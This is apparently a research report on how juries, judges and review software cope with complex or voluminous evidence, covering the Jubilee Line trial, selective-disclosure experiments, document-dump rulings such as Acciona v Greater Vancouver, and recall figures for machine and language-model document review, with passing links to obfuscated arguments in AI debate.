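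Honess, Levi and Charman (1998), in *Juror competence in processing complex information*, built a simulation from the Maxwell trial. They concluded that ordinary people could understand and evaluate complex fraud evidence and were competent to reach a verdict, provided there was some screening of jurors and focused help for those who served. In *Juror competence in serious frauds since Roskill* (2003), the same researchers explain that participants had to decide, among other tasks, whether Kevin Maxwell was guilty. The researchers assessed how well participants understood the evidence, how they reasoned about each side's case, and whether their reasoning went beyond what they had heard.

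These are measures of good reasoning, and the researchers had no independent record of what Kevin Maxwell knew or intended. If the defence had contained an error that neither side could find, a participant could have scored well on every measure and still been misled.

### Why the Jubilee Line trial collapsed

English law prohibits research into how juries reach their verdicts. The Jubilee Line jury never reached a verdict, so researchers could question its members, according to a press report carried by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association.

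The trial opened at the Old Bailey in London in June 2003 and collapsed in March 2005, after costing more than £25 million. Prosecutors alleged that two men who ran a quantity surveying firm had corrupted London Underground staff to get confidential information about contracts for a new railway extension, and had then used it to help building firms win work and claim extra payments. The prosecution eventually agreed that the judge should discharge the jury, and offered no evidence for a second trial.

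Five months later, Lloyd-Bostock interviewed 11 of the 12 original jurors for *Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case*. Eight of them had also taken part in a group discussion that tested their memory of the case. Together, without their notes, they could recall the charges, particular witnesses and much of the evidence. Four jurors had an especially good grasp of the material and helped the others.

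The defence had listed 46 files of documents, but the jurors said they could usually find what they needed. One called the volume a burden, though not because the material was hard to understand. The most common complaint was tedium, especially during the defence case. Jurors asked many questions, and one thought he had handed in about 50. In January 2004, the judge dealt with a juror's question suggesting that a line of defence questioning was a smokescreen. The juror later sent a note apologising and saying he now saw the relevance of the questioning.

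Lloyd-Bostock cautioned that jurors who say they understand a case may be wrong. This jury also hadn't heard all the evidence or begun deliberating. But the group discussion gave some support to the jurors' accounts, and the interviews show little sign that the case collapsed because the jurors couldn't follow it.

HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI), which inspects the work of public prosecutors, blamed the handling of the case. Its *Review of the Investigation and Criminal Proceedings Relating to the Jubilee Line* identifies three main causes: a badly framed charge, slow proceedings and a defendant's illness. In January 2004, the jury sat for an average of less than two hours a day, compared with the usual four and a half. The defendant who fell ill gave five days of evidence over five months. By March 2005, so much time had passed that no jury could legally be considered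 to remember the disputed evidence well enough.

The badly framed charge arose because police wanted to avoid working through a huge number of contract claims. They therefore did not establish whether anyone had used the confidential documents to make a false claim. Prosecutors instead asked the jury to infer from the defendants' possession of the documents that they intended to use them against London Underground. The defence responded by taking witnesses through the documents to show that nobody had used them, and that many could not have been used as alleged. Evidence on this one charge was spread over about ten months.

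A vague accusation thus took little effort to make and a great deal to answer. The Jubilee Line prosecutors never had to say which documents the defendants had probably used, whereas the estimator in prover-estimator debate must commit to a probability for each part of an argument. We can therefore infer little from the length of the trial about whether the defence was trying to obscure the truth, and without a verdict, it is unclear who was telling the truth.

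### What people infer from what they don't see

In theory, it is hard to hide a flaw when the audience knows that something is missing. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, from 1 to 5, and can prove it or stay silent. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers should then assume that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 will prove it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until buyers conclude that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

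In *Hiding a Flaw*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which a sender privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was closer to the true number. In another version, the sender saw two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither.

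With one number, senders revealed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of 1s and 2s. Since every number was equally likely, these rates imply that about 78% of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. Yet when receivers saw nothing, they guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, almost as if senders had hidden numbers at random.

When senders had two numbers, a receiver might see one and notice that the sender had hidden the other. Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious, so they revealed 1s and 2s twice as often, 33.4% of the time. The senders were mistaken, as receivers' guesses about hidden numbers hardly changed.

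A party to a lawsuit can often do better by showing the court genuine but unrepresentative evidence than by staying silent. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one passes any given test 70% of the time and a bad one 30%. If the seller ran one test and shows that the product passed, there is a 70% chance that the product is good. If the seller ran ten tests and shows one pass, the chance is only about 51%, because a bad product would pass at least one of ten tests 97% of the time.

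*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people make this adjustment. Senders could show at most one piece of evidence in some versions of the game and at most three in others. They chose from a pool that held either exactly that many pieces, 10 or 50. Receivers knew the size of the pool and trusted favourable evidence less when the pool was larger, so they understood that senders were choosing what to show. But they didn't discount the evidence enough, and their guesses were too high in every version.

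Receivers made errors of similar size whether senders hid evidence or selected it. Selection did more damage overall because senders used it much more often when the pool was large. A minority of senders avoided showing misleadingly good evidence when the truth was bad, even though showing it would have benefited them. Farina and colleagues also point out that requiring senders to fill their quota of evidence achieves little when they can choose from a large pool.

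So people do allow for evidence they are not shown, but too little, and in the simplest game hardly at all. A liar in court may therefore gain more by choosing which evidence to show than they would with a fully suspicious audience. Opposing parties often don't know how much evidence the other side has, which should make it even harder to allow for what is missing.

Unlike these games, real courts have an opponent who can draw attention to a gap. People also improve with practice. Farina and Leccese cite earlier experiments in which receivers learned over repeated rounds to be properly suspicious. Jurors rarely get that chance, since most hear few cases and never find out whether they were right. AI developers, however, could train judges on questions with known answers.

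### Trying fraud without a jury

The English dispute over fraud trials has continued since 1986, when a committee under Lord Roskill proposed replacing the jury in complex cases. One alternative was a special jury of people with business experience. In the debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Fraud (Trials Without a Jury) Bill*, a minister recalled that Roskill's committee had rejected that idea and that the judge Sir Robin Auld had later questioned what qualifications such jurors would need.

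Parliament passed a law in 2003 that would let a judge try a serious fraud case without a jury. *Don't blame the juror for quitting* (2005), an article reproduced by the solicitors' association, reports that after protests in the House of Lords, ministers had to accept that the power could not take effect without another vote. Ministers later tried again with a separate bill, which the Lords blocked in March 2007, according to the law reform charity JUSTICE. Both sides of the debate had cited the collapse of the Jubilee Line trial, but HMCPSI thought the case too unusual to support either.

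In July 2025, a review of the criminal courts by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, again recommended judge-only trials for serious and complex fraud. In an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trial by Jury* (2025), Lord Faulks urged ministers to adopt the recommendation, arguing that these trials were very long and expensive, and often very difficult for juries to understand.

The government proposed to remove juries from most criminal cases, not only fraud cases, and its Courts and Tribunals Bill included a separate clause on complex or lengthy cases. In October 2026 a new Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, abandoned the wider plan but kept the proposal for judge-only trials in long and technical fraud and financial cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026). The change was not yet law on 9 October. The House of Commons was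 due to debate the bill's remaining stages on 13 October, according to the Justice Committee, a group of MPs that had examined the bill.

Supporters of the change have made two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that juries can't understand complex fraud, but the Maxwell and Jubilee Line studies give this little support. It is also unclear whether a judge would do better. Greene cites research in which judges made the same reasoning errors as laypeople. A Federal Judicial Center report on jury size and complex cases argues that groups remember more, catch more errors and are more likely to include somebody very able.

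Judges and juries sometimes disagree. Devine and colleagues describe a survey of 3,500 American trials. The judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of them, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. Judge-only trials might therefore produce more convictions, but these figures don't show whether the extra convictions would be correct.

The second argument is that long trials impose too much on jurors. A minister made this argument in a committee debate in April 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026). The evidence for it is much stronger. Jubilee Line jurors told Lloyd-Bostock about lost promotions, debts and employers who tried to dismiss them. It is less certain that judges sitting alone would finish much sooner. In *Complex Fraud Trials without Juries?*, the barristers Herd and Vickers (2026)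 objected that the government had no evidence that trials would be shorter, and the Justice Committee also asked for firmer evidence of the savings. Much of the delay in the Jubilee Line trial came from the charge, the illness and the gaps between hearings, which a judge sitting alone would not necessarily have avoided.

### Flaws that nobody in the room can find

In a mock trial, the experimenters write or choose the evidence, so they usually know which side should win. Mock trials are therefore better than real verdicts for establishing the first condition of an obfuscated argument, that its conclusion is false. But the jurors normally have the information that would expose a bad argument. If notes, questions or plainer language improve their decisions, their difficulty was information overload.

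The disclosure games test concealment and selection. The sender always knows the hidden number or the missing evidence, and could reveal the truth, or more of it, at no cost. None of this work recreates the third condition, in which both sides look for an error and neither can find it.

A mock trial could test whether jurors accept flawed arguments for reasons other than overload, using the kind of physics problem that Barnes and Christiano used. One expert would present a long argument for an answer the experimenters knew to be false, and another would have a fixed number of hours to find the mistake. The jury would hear only the arguments that survived this search, along with sound arguments of the same length that had survived a similar one. If jurors accepted the false arguments as often as the sound ones, even with notes, plain language and time to ask questions, the cause would be something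 other than overload.

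## Document dumps and discovery costs in surveys and court rulings

Jurors see only the evidence that lawyers choose to present in court. In a civil case, the parties exchange far more material earlier, during discovery. That is a party's best chance to gain an advantage through the sheer volume of material, either by sending its opponent too much or by requesting too much.

### How the two tactics work

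In a document dump, a party answers a request with a mass of irrelevant or disorganised documents, and its opponent has to find the useful ones. Suppose a company holds 100,000 emails, of which 2,000 are relevant, and having a lawyer read each one costs $1. If the company sorts them, it pays $100,000 and its opponent pays $2,000 to read the relevant ones. If the company sends everything, it pays almost nothing and its opponent pays $100,000.

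A dump can also hide something. Talbott and Goldman (1998), in *Games Lawyers Play*, compare discovery to a shell game in which one player hides a pea under one of n shells. If the hider gives nothing away, the finder has a 1 in n chance of picking the right one, and every irrelevant file adds a shell. A dump meant to exhaust the other side's budget is attrition, but burying a known memo in one comes close to concealment because the hider knows where the pea is.

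Over-discovery puts the cost on the party that holds the documents. In the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs (Campos and Li, 2018, *Discovery Disclosure and Deterrence*), so a request that takes an hour to write can force the other side to search years of email at its own expense. In 1989 the judge Frank Easterbrook argued that litigants use the threat of such costs to extract settlements. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (Lahav, 2018) illustrates his argument with a $100 claim that has an even chance of success and is therefore worth $50. If defending it to the end would cost $100, the defendant saves money by settling for anything under $150. If the plaintiff can credibly threaten to raise the defense cost to $150, that limit rises to $200.

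Lahav objects that Easterbrook had no data on how often this happens, and that defendants can do it too. An employer accused of discrimination can demand the plaintiff's private emails or a psychological examination.

Four of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, deal with these tactics:

- Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case.
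- Rule 26(g) makes a lawyer sign every request, response and objection. The signature certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the purpose is not to harass, delay or needlessly increase costs. A judge must penalise a violation that has no substantial justification.
- Rule 34(b)(2)(E) requires a party to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or to organise and label them to match the request.
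- Rule 37 lets a party ask the judge to compel a proper answer, usually at the expense of whoever loses that motion. If a party disobeys the resulting order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, exclude evidence or end the case.

Rule 34 regulates the order of documents more than their quantity, and a company with chaotic files may hand them over much as they are. Judges can also make the party asking for documents pay for the search. In the Kansas case *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems*, Larry Lawson and the company he was suing spent months on what the court called an "unworkable, costly, and largely fruitless" search of the company's electronic files. Spirit then searched the files with review software and asked the court to make Lawson pay for it. A magistrate judge did so, and the district judge upheld that order in 2020.

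### What discovery usually costs

Most lawsuits involve little discovery. *Empirical Research on Civil Discovery* (McKenna and Wiggins, 1998) describes a 1978 study of more than 3,000 federal cases from six metropolitan districts. The court files recorded no formal discovery in 52% of the cases and more than ten requests in fewer than 5%. The files probably understate the total, because lawyers often don't file discovery papers. A telephone survey in the same study suggested that the files captured about three quarters of the discovery activity.

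The best-known cost figures come from Lee and Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In 2009 they surveyed 2,000 lawyers who had recently litigated federal cases, and asked each about a specific case. This was better than asking for general views on discovery costs, as a 2008 survey of trial lawyers did. In that survey, 85% thought litigation, and discovery in particular, was too expensive.

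According to Lahav, the median cost of discovery in the Center's survey was $15,000 for plaintiffs, about 1.6% of the stakes, and $20,000 for defendants, about 3.3%. Costs were low except in the most expensive 5% of cases, and after inflation they had hardly changed since 1997. In cases where a party had requested electronic documents, the median plaintiff's lawyer attributed only 5% of discovery costs to those documents, and the median defendant's lawyer attributed 10%. The figures for electronic documents are 17 years old, and parties now store much more data.

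Moss (2009), in *Litigation Discovery Cannot Be Optimal but Could Be Better*, cites a 1998 study in which discovery made up half of all litigation costs in federal cases. But in the costliest 5% of cases, it made up 90% of litigation costs and came to 32% of the amount in dispute.

The median can be modest despite such costs because it doesn't depend on how large the largest values are. Suppose that 95 lawsuits each cost $20,000 in discovery and five each cost $5 million. The median is $20,000, but the average is $269,000, and the five large cases account for 93% of the total. A lawyer who says that discovery is usually cheap and a company that says it spends heavily on discovery can therefore both be right.

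Larger stakes and more complicated facts both raise costs, but neither fully explains the most expensive cases. Lee and Willging estimated that a 1% increase in the stakes raised costs by about 0.25%, so a case with a hundred times the stakes would cost only about three times as much. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of complexity raised costs by 11% for plaintiffs and 13% for defendants. These are averages, and a few cases cost far more than they would suggest. The patent litigation between Apple and Samsung cost the two companies about $1 billion in total, although Lahav points out that this was roughly two weeks of iPhone sales.

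Lahav concludes that needless cost-raising is unlikely to be a problem in most cases. The figures support her, but someone trying to win by sheer length would be unlikely to choose a typical $20,000 lawsuit. The survey also measured what discovery cost, not whether anyone abused it. Cost doesn't settle that question, because a legitimate search through a large company's records can be very expensive and a small document dump can be cheap.

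### Four million documents about a sewage plant

*Acciona v Greater Vancouver* (2025) tests how a court treats sheer volume. Acciona Wastewater Solutions had a contract to design, build and partly finance a sewage plant for Metro Vancouver, a regional government in British Columbia. Metro ended the contract in October 2021. Acciona sued for more than C$250 million, and Metro countersued for more than C$1 billion, according to New West Record's *B.C. Supreme Court judge rejects Metro Vancouver's request to delay sewage plant*.

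Acciona and Metro agreed on a protocol for exchanging documents, using search terms and software that learns from lawyers' decisions how to rank documents by relevance. According to *The State of Document Dumping in BC after Acciona* (Nguyen, 2026), they chose different versions of the software. Acciona's learned from a fixed set of examples, while Metro's kept learning as its lawyers worked. Metro reduced about 8 million documents to 224,367 (roughly 3% of them), while Acciona reduced about 16 million to 3,903,780 (roughly 24%).

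Metro then ran its own software over Acciona's list and counted only 1,714,099 unique documents. At one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, one lawyer would need more than 32 years to read every document on the list and about 14 to read the unique ones. Metro called the production a dump and asked the court to make Acciona remove the irrelevant and duplicate documents.

Justice Bruce Elwood refused on 7 July 2025. He described a document dump as an "abusive, old-school practice" in which a party discloses many irrelevant and disorganised documents to inflict cost and confusion, and sometimes to hide damaging ones. In his view, no particular number of irrelevant documents made a production a dump. Metro had pointed out that Acciona's review had low precision, where precision is the share of listed documents that were relevant. Elwood treated precision as one factor among several, and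 warned that pursuing high precision could cost more than it was worth and lead parties to leave out relevant documents.

Elwood could order a new list only if the existing one was so deficient throughout that it was not meaningful, reliable and complete, or if the party had shown a "dilatory and casual attitude" to producing documents. The evidence suggested otherwise. North Shore News' *Metro loses legal bid in feud over millions of documents* reports that Acciona had collected almost 29 million documents. It had checked nearly half a million by hand because the software couldn't review them, and had removed almost 150,000 irrelevant ones over the previous year. Elwood accepted that many irrelevant documents remained, but thought it unfair to say that Acciona had knowingly produced some 750,000 of them. LIANS's *Technology-assisted document review processes* quotes his finding of no evidence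 that Acciona intended to obscure the process or shift its costs to Metro.

Elwood agreed with Metro that a recipient should not have to weed out an undue number of irrelevant documents. But Gowling WLG's *BC Court Clarifies Standards For AI-assisted Document Production In Acciona v GVSDD* (2025) notes that he did not require perfection and wanted the rules applied flexibly in cases with very many documents. Metro had also failed to show that repeating the review would be worth the cost. Elwood told the two sides to work together to look for more search terms or automated ways to shrink the list.

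Two months earlier, he had refused to move the trial from March 2027 to September 2028 or later. Metro had cited the 3.9 million documents as a major reason for the delay. He replied that Metro was a sophisticated litigant with a leading law firm, and might have to devote more resources to the case. Waiting would also have put Acciona's evidence at risk, since one of its senior witnesses had died and three had retired. A small contractor facing the same list might not have had the extra resources.

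In May 2026, the parties dropped both lawsuits after mediation and before trial, and Acciona agreed to pay Metro $235 million, according to CFJC Today's *Settlement reached in legal fight over pricey B.C. wastewater treatment facility* (2026). Parties settle for many reasons, so the payment is weak evidence about who was right. But any advantage the long list gave Acciona was not enough for it to avoid a large payment.

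Lawyers on either side had probably read only a fraction of the documents on the list. If one of them was damaging, neither side may have known where it was. This is closer to an obfuscated argument than a memo that one side has deliberately buried. But Metro's software had already cut the number of documents by more than half. A large set of documents is also not an argument, since the court did not have to accept any conclusion just because Metro had failed to read everything.

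### When judges do find a dump

Nguyen compares *Acciona* with eight other British Columbia decisions about alleged document dumps. Courts upheld the allegation in six. Two of the six, both called *Nijjar v Nijjar*, concern the same production, and the second came after *Acciona*.

| Case | What the party produced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Morrison Creek* (2018) | A list that gave only folder titles | The court struck out the defence, citing also a missing affidavit and a pattern of obfuscation and delay |
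| *Reehal* (2020) | A spreadsheet of hundreds or thousands of transactions, without headings or order | The court found a breach of its order, but not contempt |
| *Source Electrical* (2021) | Voluminous, disorganised labour records | The party had to answer written questions that made it organise them |
| *Nijjar* (2022 and 2025) | 33,297 mostly irrelevant documents | The court drew an inference against him, partly because he had also interfered with documents and withheld others |
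| *Larkin* (2023) | Several hundred pages, filed late in an appeal | The appeal court refused to accept them as new evidence |

In *Pro-Sys* (2011), the court did not decide whether there had been a document dump, but ordered further disclosure in a readable format. In *Yen* (2024), it cleared a company of dumping. The company had disclosed hundreds of thousands of documents after a careful process that involved machine learning and review by lawyers.

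Courts therefore let the largest productions stand and condemned fairly small ones, including a list that gave too little information. Judges looked mainly at whether a party had made an honest effort to sort its material. A company with good software and a written protocol can prove this more easily than an individual with a spreadsheet, yet still impose a heavy burden on its opponent. The worst penalties also had causes besides the dump, so the table probably overstates the penalty for a dump alone.

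Large construction companies can also lose these disputes, as Walsh did in Ontario's *Gowing v Walsh* (2023). According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Overproduce at Your Peril*, the court found that Walsh had produced more than 270,000 irrelevant documents, about a quarter of its total but far fewer than Metro complained of in *Acciona*. The court ordered Walsh to do better. But ConstructConnect reports that Gowing and Walsh had never agreed on search terms or on whose files to search, despite a procedural order. Walsh's lawyers defended the result as an "error bias in favour of inclusion".

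In the American case *Flynn v. Love*, a plaintiff who had no lawyer answered a request by offering 30 boxes of documents in a storage shed, without saying where the shed was. After the judge told him to cooperate, he sent a single PDF file of 2,625 pages. The judge gave him 30 days to comply and made him pay the defendants' legal fees for the dispute, according to an article on JD Supra.

In *Murphy v. Piper* (2018), a case about poor care in Minnesota's state facilities, the defendants produced nearly 170,000 documents a few weeks before depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The documents ran to almost 2.6 million pages, about a thousand times as many as in *Flynn*, and made up roughly 72% of everything the defendants produced. The judge imposed no penalty. K&L Gates' *Murphy v. Piper* explains that the plaintiff had fought to keep his requests broad.

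*Murphy* shows how over-discovery can excuse a document dump. A plaintiff who doesn't know where the damaging documents are has good reason to request a wide range of files, but then has little ground to complain when they all arrive. A narrower request would produce files that are easier to get through, but it might miss the document that matters.

### The 2015 limits and whom they protect

Since 2015, Rule 26(b)(1) has listed six factors for deciding whether discovery is proportional:

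- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- the parties' relative access to relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

Most of this test was in the rules before 2015. A separate paragraph required judges to limit discovery whose burden outweighed its likely benefit, and it included every factor on the list except relative access to information. The 2015 amendments added that factor and moved the test into the definition of what a party may request. They also removed the judge's power to extend discovery, for good cause, to anything relevant to the subject matter of a lawsuit, which had been the ordinary scope when broad discovery began in 1938.

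According to a paper by Gelbach and Kobayashi that Campos and Li quote, the reformers assumed that judges and lawyers had rarely used the old test partly because they didn't realise it applied to their cases. Putting the test in a more prominent place would help with that. Six years before the amendments, Moss gave a different explanation, which would apply equally to the new text. A judge has to compare the cost of evidence with its value before anyone has seen it. Its value depends on how strong the rest of the case is, since new evidence matters most in a close case, and the judge needs evidence to tell whether a case is close.

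Weak plaintiffs can claim to have strong cases, so judges have little choice but to treat similar-looking cases alike. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. Suppose ten plaintiffs ask for the same kind of search, which would turn up evidence worth $1 million in one case and nothing in the other nine. The average benefit is $100,000. If each search costs $200,000, a judge who can't tell the cases apart refuses all ten, and the one plaintiff with a good claim never gets the evidence. If each search costs $50,000, the judge allows all ten, and nine defendants spend a total of $450,000 on searches that find nothing. Proportionality can therefore permit too much discovery in weak cases and too little in strong ones.

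Moss proposes that judges postpone expensive searches in borderline disputes until after summary judgment, the stage at which a judge dismisses claims too weak to need a trial. The surviving cases are stronger on average and more likely to be close. The defendant would have to preserve the documents in the meantime. But some plaintiffs need the expensive evidence to survive summary judgment, and Moss acknowledges that judges might use the proposal to deny too much discovery.

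The limits can also protect a party that has something to hide. Lahav points out that such a party has a strong incentive to describe a well-targeted request as a fishing expedition. In 1996, contaminated apple juice killed one child and put at least 25 in hospital. The US Army had already told the manufacturer that its plant's sanitation was inadequate, but the company did not disclose the letter when the injured children sued. Their lawyer learned of it from an anonymous voicemail and got a copy from the Army. Without that tip, he could only have told a judge that the files might contain something damaging.

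Sometimes even the party that holds the evidence doesn't know what it shows. When families sued General Motors over crashes in Cobalt cars, the company had traced the fault to the ignition switch but did not understand why the switch failed. An expert working for one of the plaintiffs discovered why. Lahav argues that stricter discovery rules might have denied her the access she needed. The case bears on obfuscated arguments because neither side could locate the flaw at the start, but one capable investigator with access to the evidence was able to find it.

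The effects of such limits are hard to measure because American lawyers exchange discovery requests privately and usually involve the court only when they disagree. Lahav proposes that lawyers file every request and response in the court's electronic docket so that researchers can count them. Utah's state courts provide some evidence about a related reform, which set the amount of discovery according to the value of the case. Researchers found that more cases settled and cases ended sooner. Lahav notes that the researchers could not tell whether parties were settling with less information. If they were, the faster resolutions may have hurt plaintiffs who never learned how strong their claims were.

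### Disputes that never reach a judge

Courts upheld the allegation of document dumping in six of the eight British Columbia decisions, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often parties dump documents. A dump leads to a ruling only if the recipient notices it, can afford to complain and doesn't settle first. The tactic works best when the recipient gives up or never realises that the documents included a crucial page, and those cases produce no ruling on the dump.

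Lawyers' own accounts suggest that important facts often stay hidden. In research on Chicago lawyers published in 1980, Wayne Brazil found that 95% had worked on cases that settled without the opposing lawyer learning "arguably significant" information in a deposition. The finding is more than 40 years old and covers facts that were withheld as well as facts buried in documents. Lahav also warns that the lawyers may have been boasting.

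Withheld evidence sometimes becomes public through other people's lawsuits. Talbott and Goldman describe how General Motors withheld crash-test results on its fuel tanks from more than 100 plaintiffs who had sued over truck fires. The results became known only when lawyers for another plaintiff found them independently. A researcher reading the earlier case files would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

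Something similar happened to a family that sued Goodyear over a tyre they said was prone to blowouts. They asked for the company's test results, did not get them, and settled. Their lawyer later learned from a news report that the tests had been disclosed in a different trial. Every judge who reviewed the case agreed that Goodyear had withheld evidence it should have released. In 2017, however, the US Supreme Court limited the family's award to the legal fees that the misconduct had caused. Lahav considers this too small a penalty given how much a company can gain by hiding such evidence.

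## Measured performance of machine review on large document sets

A document dump is costly mainly because somebody has to read the documents. Technology-assisted review cuts that cost with software like that used by Acciona and Metro to rank their documents. Lawyers use it to pick out what they must hand over and to sort what they receive. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), litigators first used it experimentally in 2008 and in a civil case in 2012.

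### How the software searches

A review often starts with a seed set, a group of documents that lawyers have marked as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words, phrases and other features, such as the sender or date, distinguish the two groups. It then ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In continuous active learning, lawyers read the documents at the top of the ranking, and the software keeps retraining on their decisions and re-ranking the rest.

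The lawyers also need a rule for when to stop, such as when the top-ranked documents are nearly all irrelevant or when a statistical estimate suggests that they have found enough. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes a range of such rules. Finally, the lawyers check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

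Recall is the share of relevant documents that a review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and a review reaches 80% recall at 50% precision. People read the 16,000 documents it selects, find 8,000 relevant ones and miss the other 2,000.

The missed documents make up only about 0.2% of the 984,000 discarded. A lawyer could truthfully tell the court that 99.8% of the discarded pile is irrelevant, but 99% of the whole collection was irrelevant before anyone searched it. Sampling the discarded pile gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a sample of 1,500 documents includes three relevant ones, recall could plausibly be from about 58% to 95%.

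If the case depends on a single document, there is a one in five chance that the review missed it. This assumes that the document is no easier or harder to find than the other relevant ones.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Damaging documents may be harder to find. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a keyword search system that held about 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers asked for further searches until they were satisfied that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

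Blair and Maron then took samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that the searches had missed them. Across the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% but recall only 20%. The recall figure was an upper limit, because Blair and Maron hadn't sampled everything the searches missed. The lawyers could see that most of what they had found was relevant, but they couldn't see what the searches had missed.

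One set of searches used the word "accident" to find documents about an accident. People who criticised what had happened used that word, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A keyword search could therefore miss the documents most likely to hurt the company. In another search, Blair and Maron found five names for the same system. They searched for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time.

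These lawyers were searching a collection built for their own client's defence, so they had good reason to search it well. As in *Acciona*, a party may not know where its own damaging documents are. But Blair and Maron found many of the documents the lawyers had missed. Their study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which might be affordable in a large lawsuit but not in a small one.

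### Software against human readers

Lawyers long assumed that having people read everything was the safest alternative to a search. This assumption could be tested with a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered requests in a mock lawsuit. For each request, a senior lawyer settled disputes about which documents were relevant.

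*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared two teams that used technology-assisted review with law students and professional reviewers who had read samples of the same collection. Over five requests, the two teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, and people read only 1.9% of the documents. The human reviewers averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision. The difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant, and the human reviewers had higher recall on two of the five requests.

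Many of the human errors were simple. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed and judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer had marked an email as irrelevant to a request about shredding documents, even though its writer said he would be shredding until 11am.

Grossman and Cormack chose these two of the eleven participating teams because they seemed most likely to beat human review, and Cormack had worked on one of the entries. The results show what skilled teams could achieve with software, which may be more than an ordinary law firm could. Later software needed less skill. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that in TREC's 2016 evaluation a fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two efforts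 with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the level at which recall and precision are equal.

In *Moore v. Publicis* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck cited the 2011 study and wrote that a review method should aim for higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. But Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argued in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that human attorneys were better reviewers than software.

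### Language models as reviewers

By 2026, Keeling was reporting strong results for tools built on large language models, which follow written instructions about what counts as relevant and need no seed set. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports a test of one such tool, aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. The published version gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision, while an earlier draft gave recall as 89%. The tool performed less consistently when sorting documents by legal issue.

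Keeling's law firm, Redgrave, ran a larger comparison on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, while 24 reviewers worked through the documents with an older active-learning tool. Without seeing either set of results, an expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

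Keeling, in *Results Are In*, and Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give the main figures:

| | Language model | Reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The reviewers missed more than a third of the relevant documents, yet only 3% of what they discarded was relevant. Their own quality check was even more misleading than that 3% figure, since its result, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, was that they had found 100% of the relevant material. The check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, and the software had learned from those mistakes.

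Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison was unfair because people made the final decision in one review and the model made it in the other. When people made the final decision in both, recall was 64% with the older software and 59.5% with the language model. When the software made the final decision in both, recall was 97.2% with the older software and 88% with the language model. The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had sent reviewers about 76% of the whole collection.

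A better comparison is with Cormack and Grossman's own method, which learned from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and roughly matched the language model. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in that result because they trademarked the name "Continuous Active Learning", as Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) note in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*. Keeling's account appeared on the blog of Relativity, which sells both of the tools he compared.

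The cost saving is also uncertain. The 18 hours cover only the lawyer's time, and Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges customers who exceed their allowance. Cormack and Grossman's own method still needed the 2,000 human decisions, but it ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware after the documents had been converted into a suitable form, which took less than an hour.

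These recall figures also depend on whose judgement counts as correct. The expert and the reviewers agreed on only about 32% of the documents that either had marked as relevant. Cormack and Grossman found similar or lower agreement between professional reviewers in earlier studies. After the test, the Redgrave expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the model had marked relevant. He read the model's reasons and changed his mind about ten of the documents.

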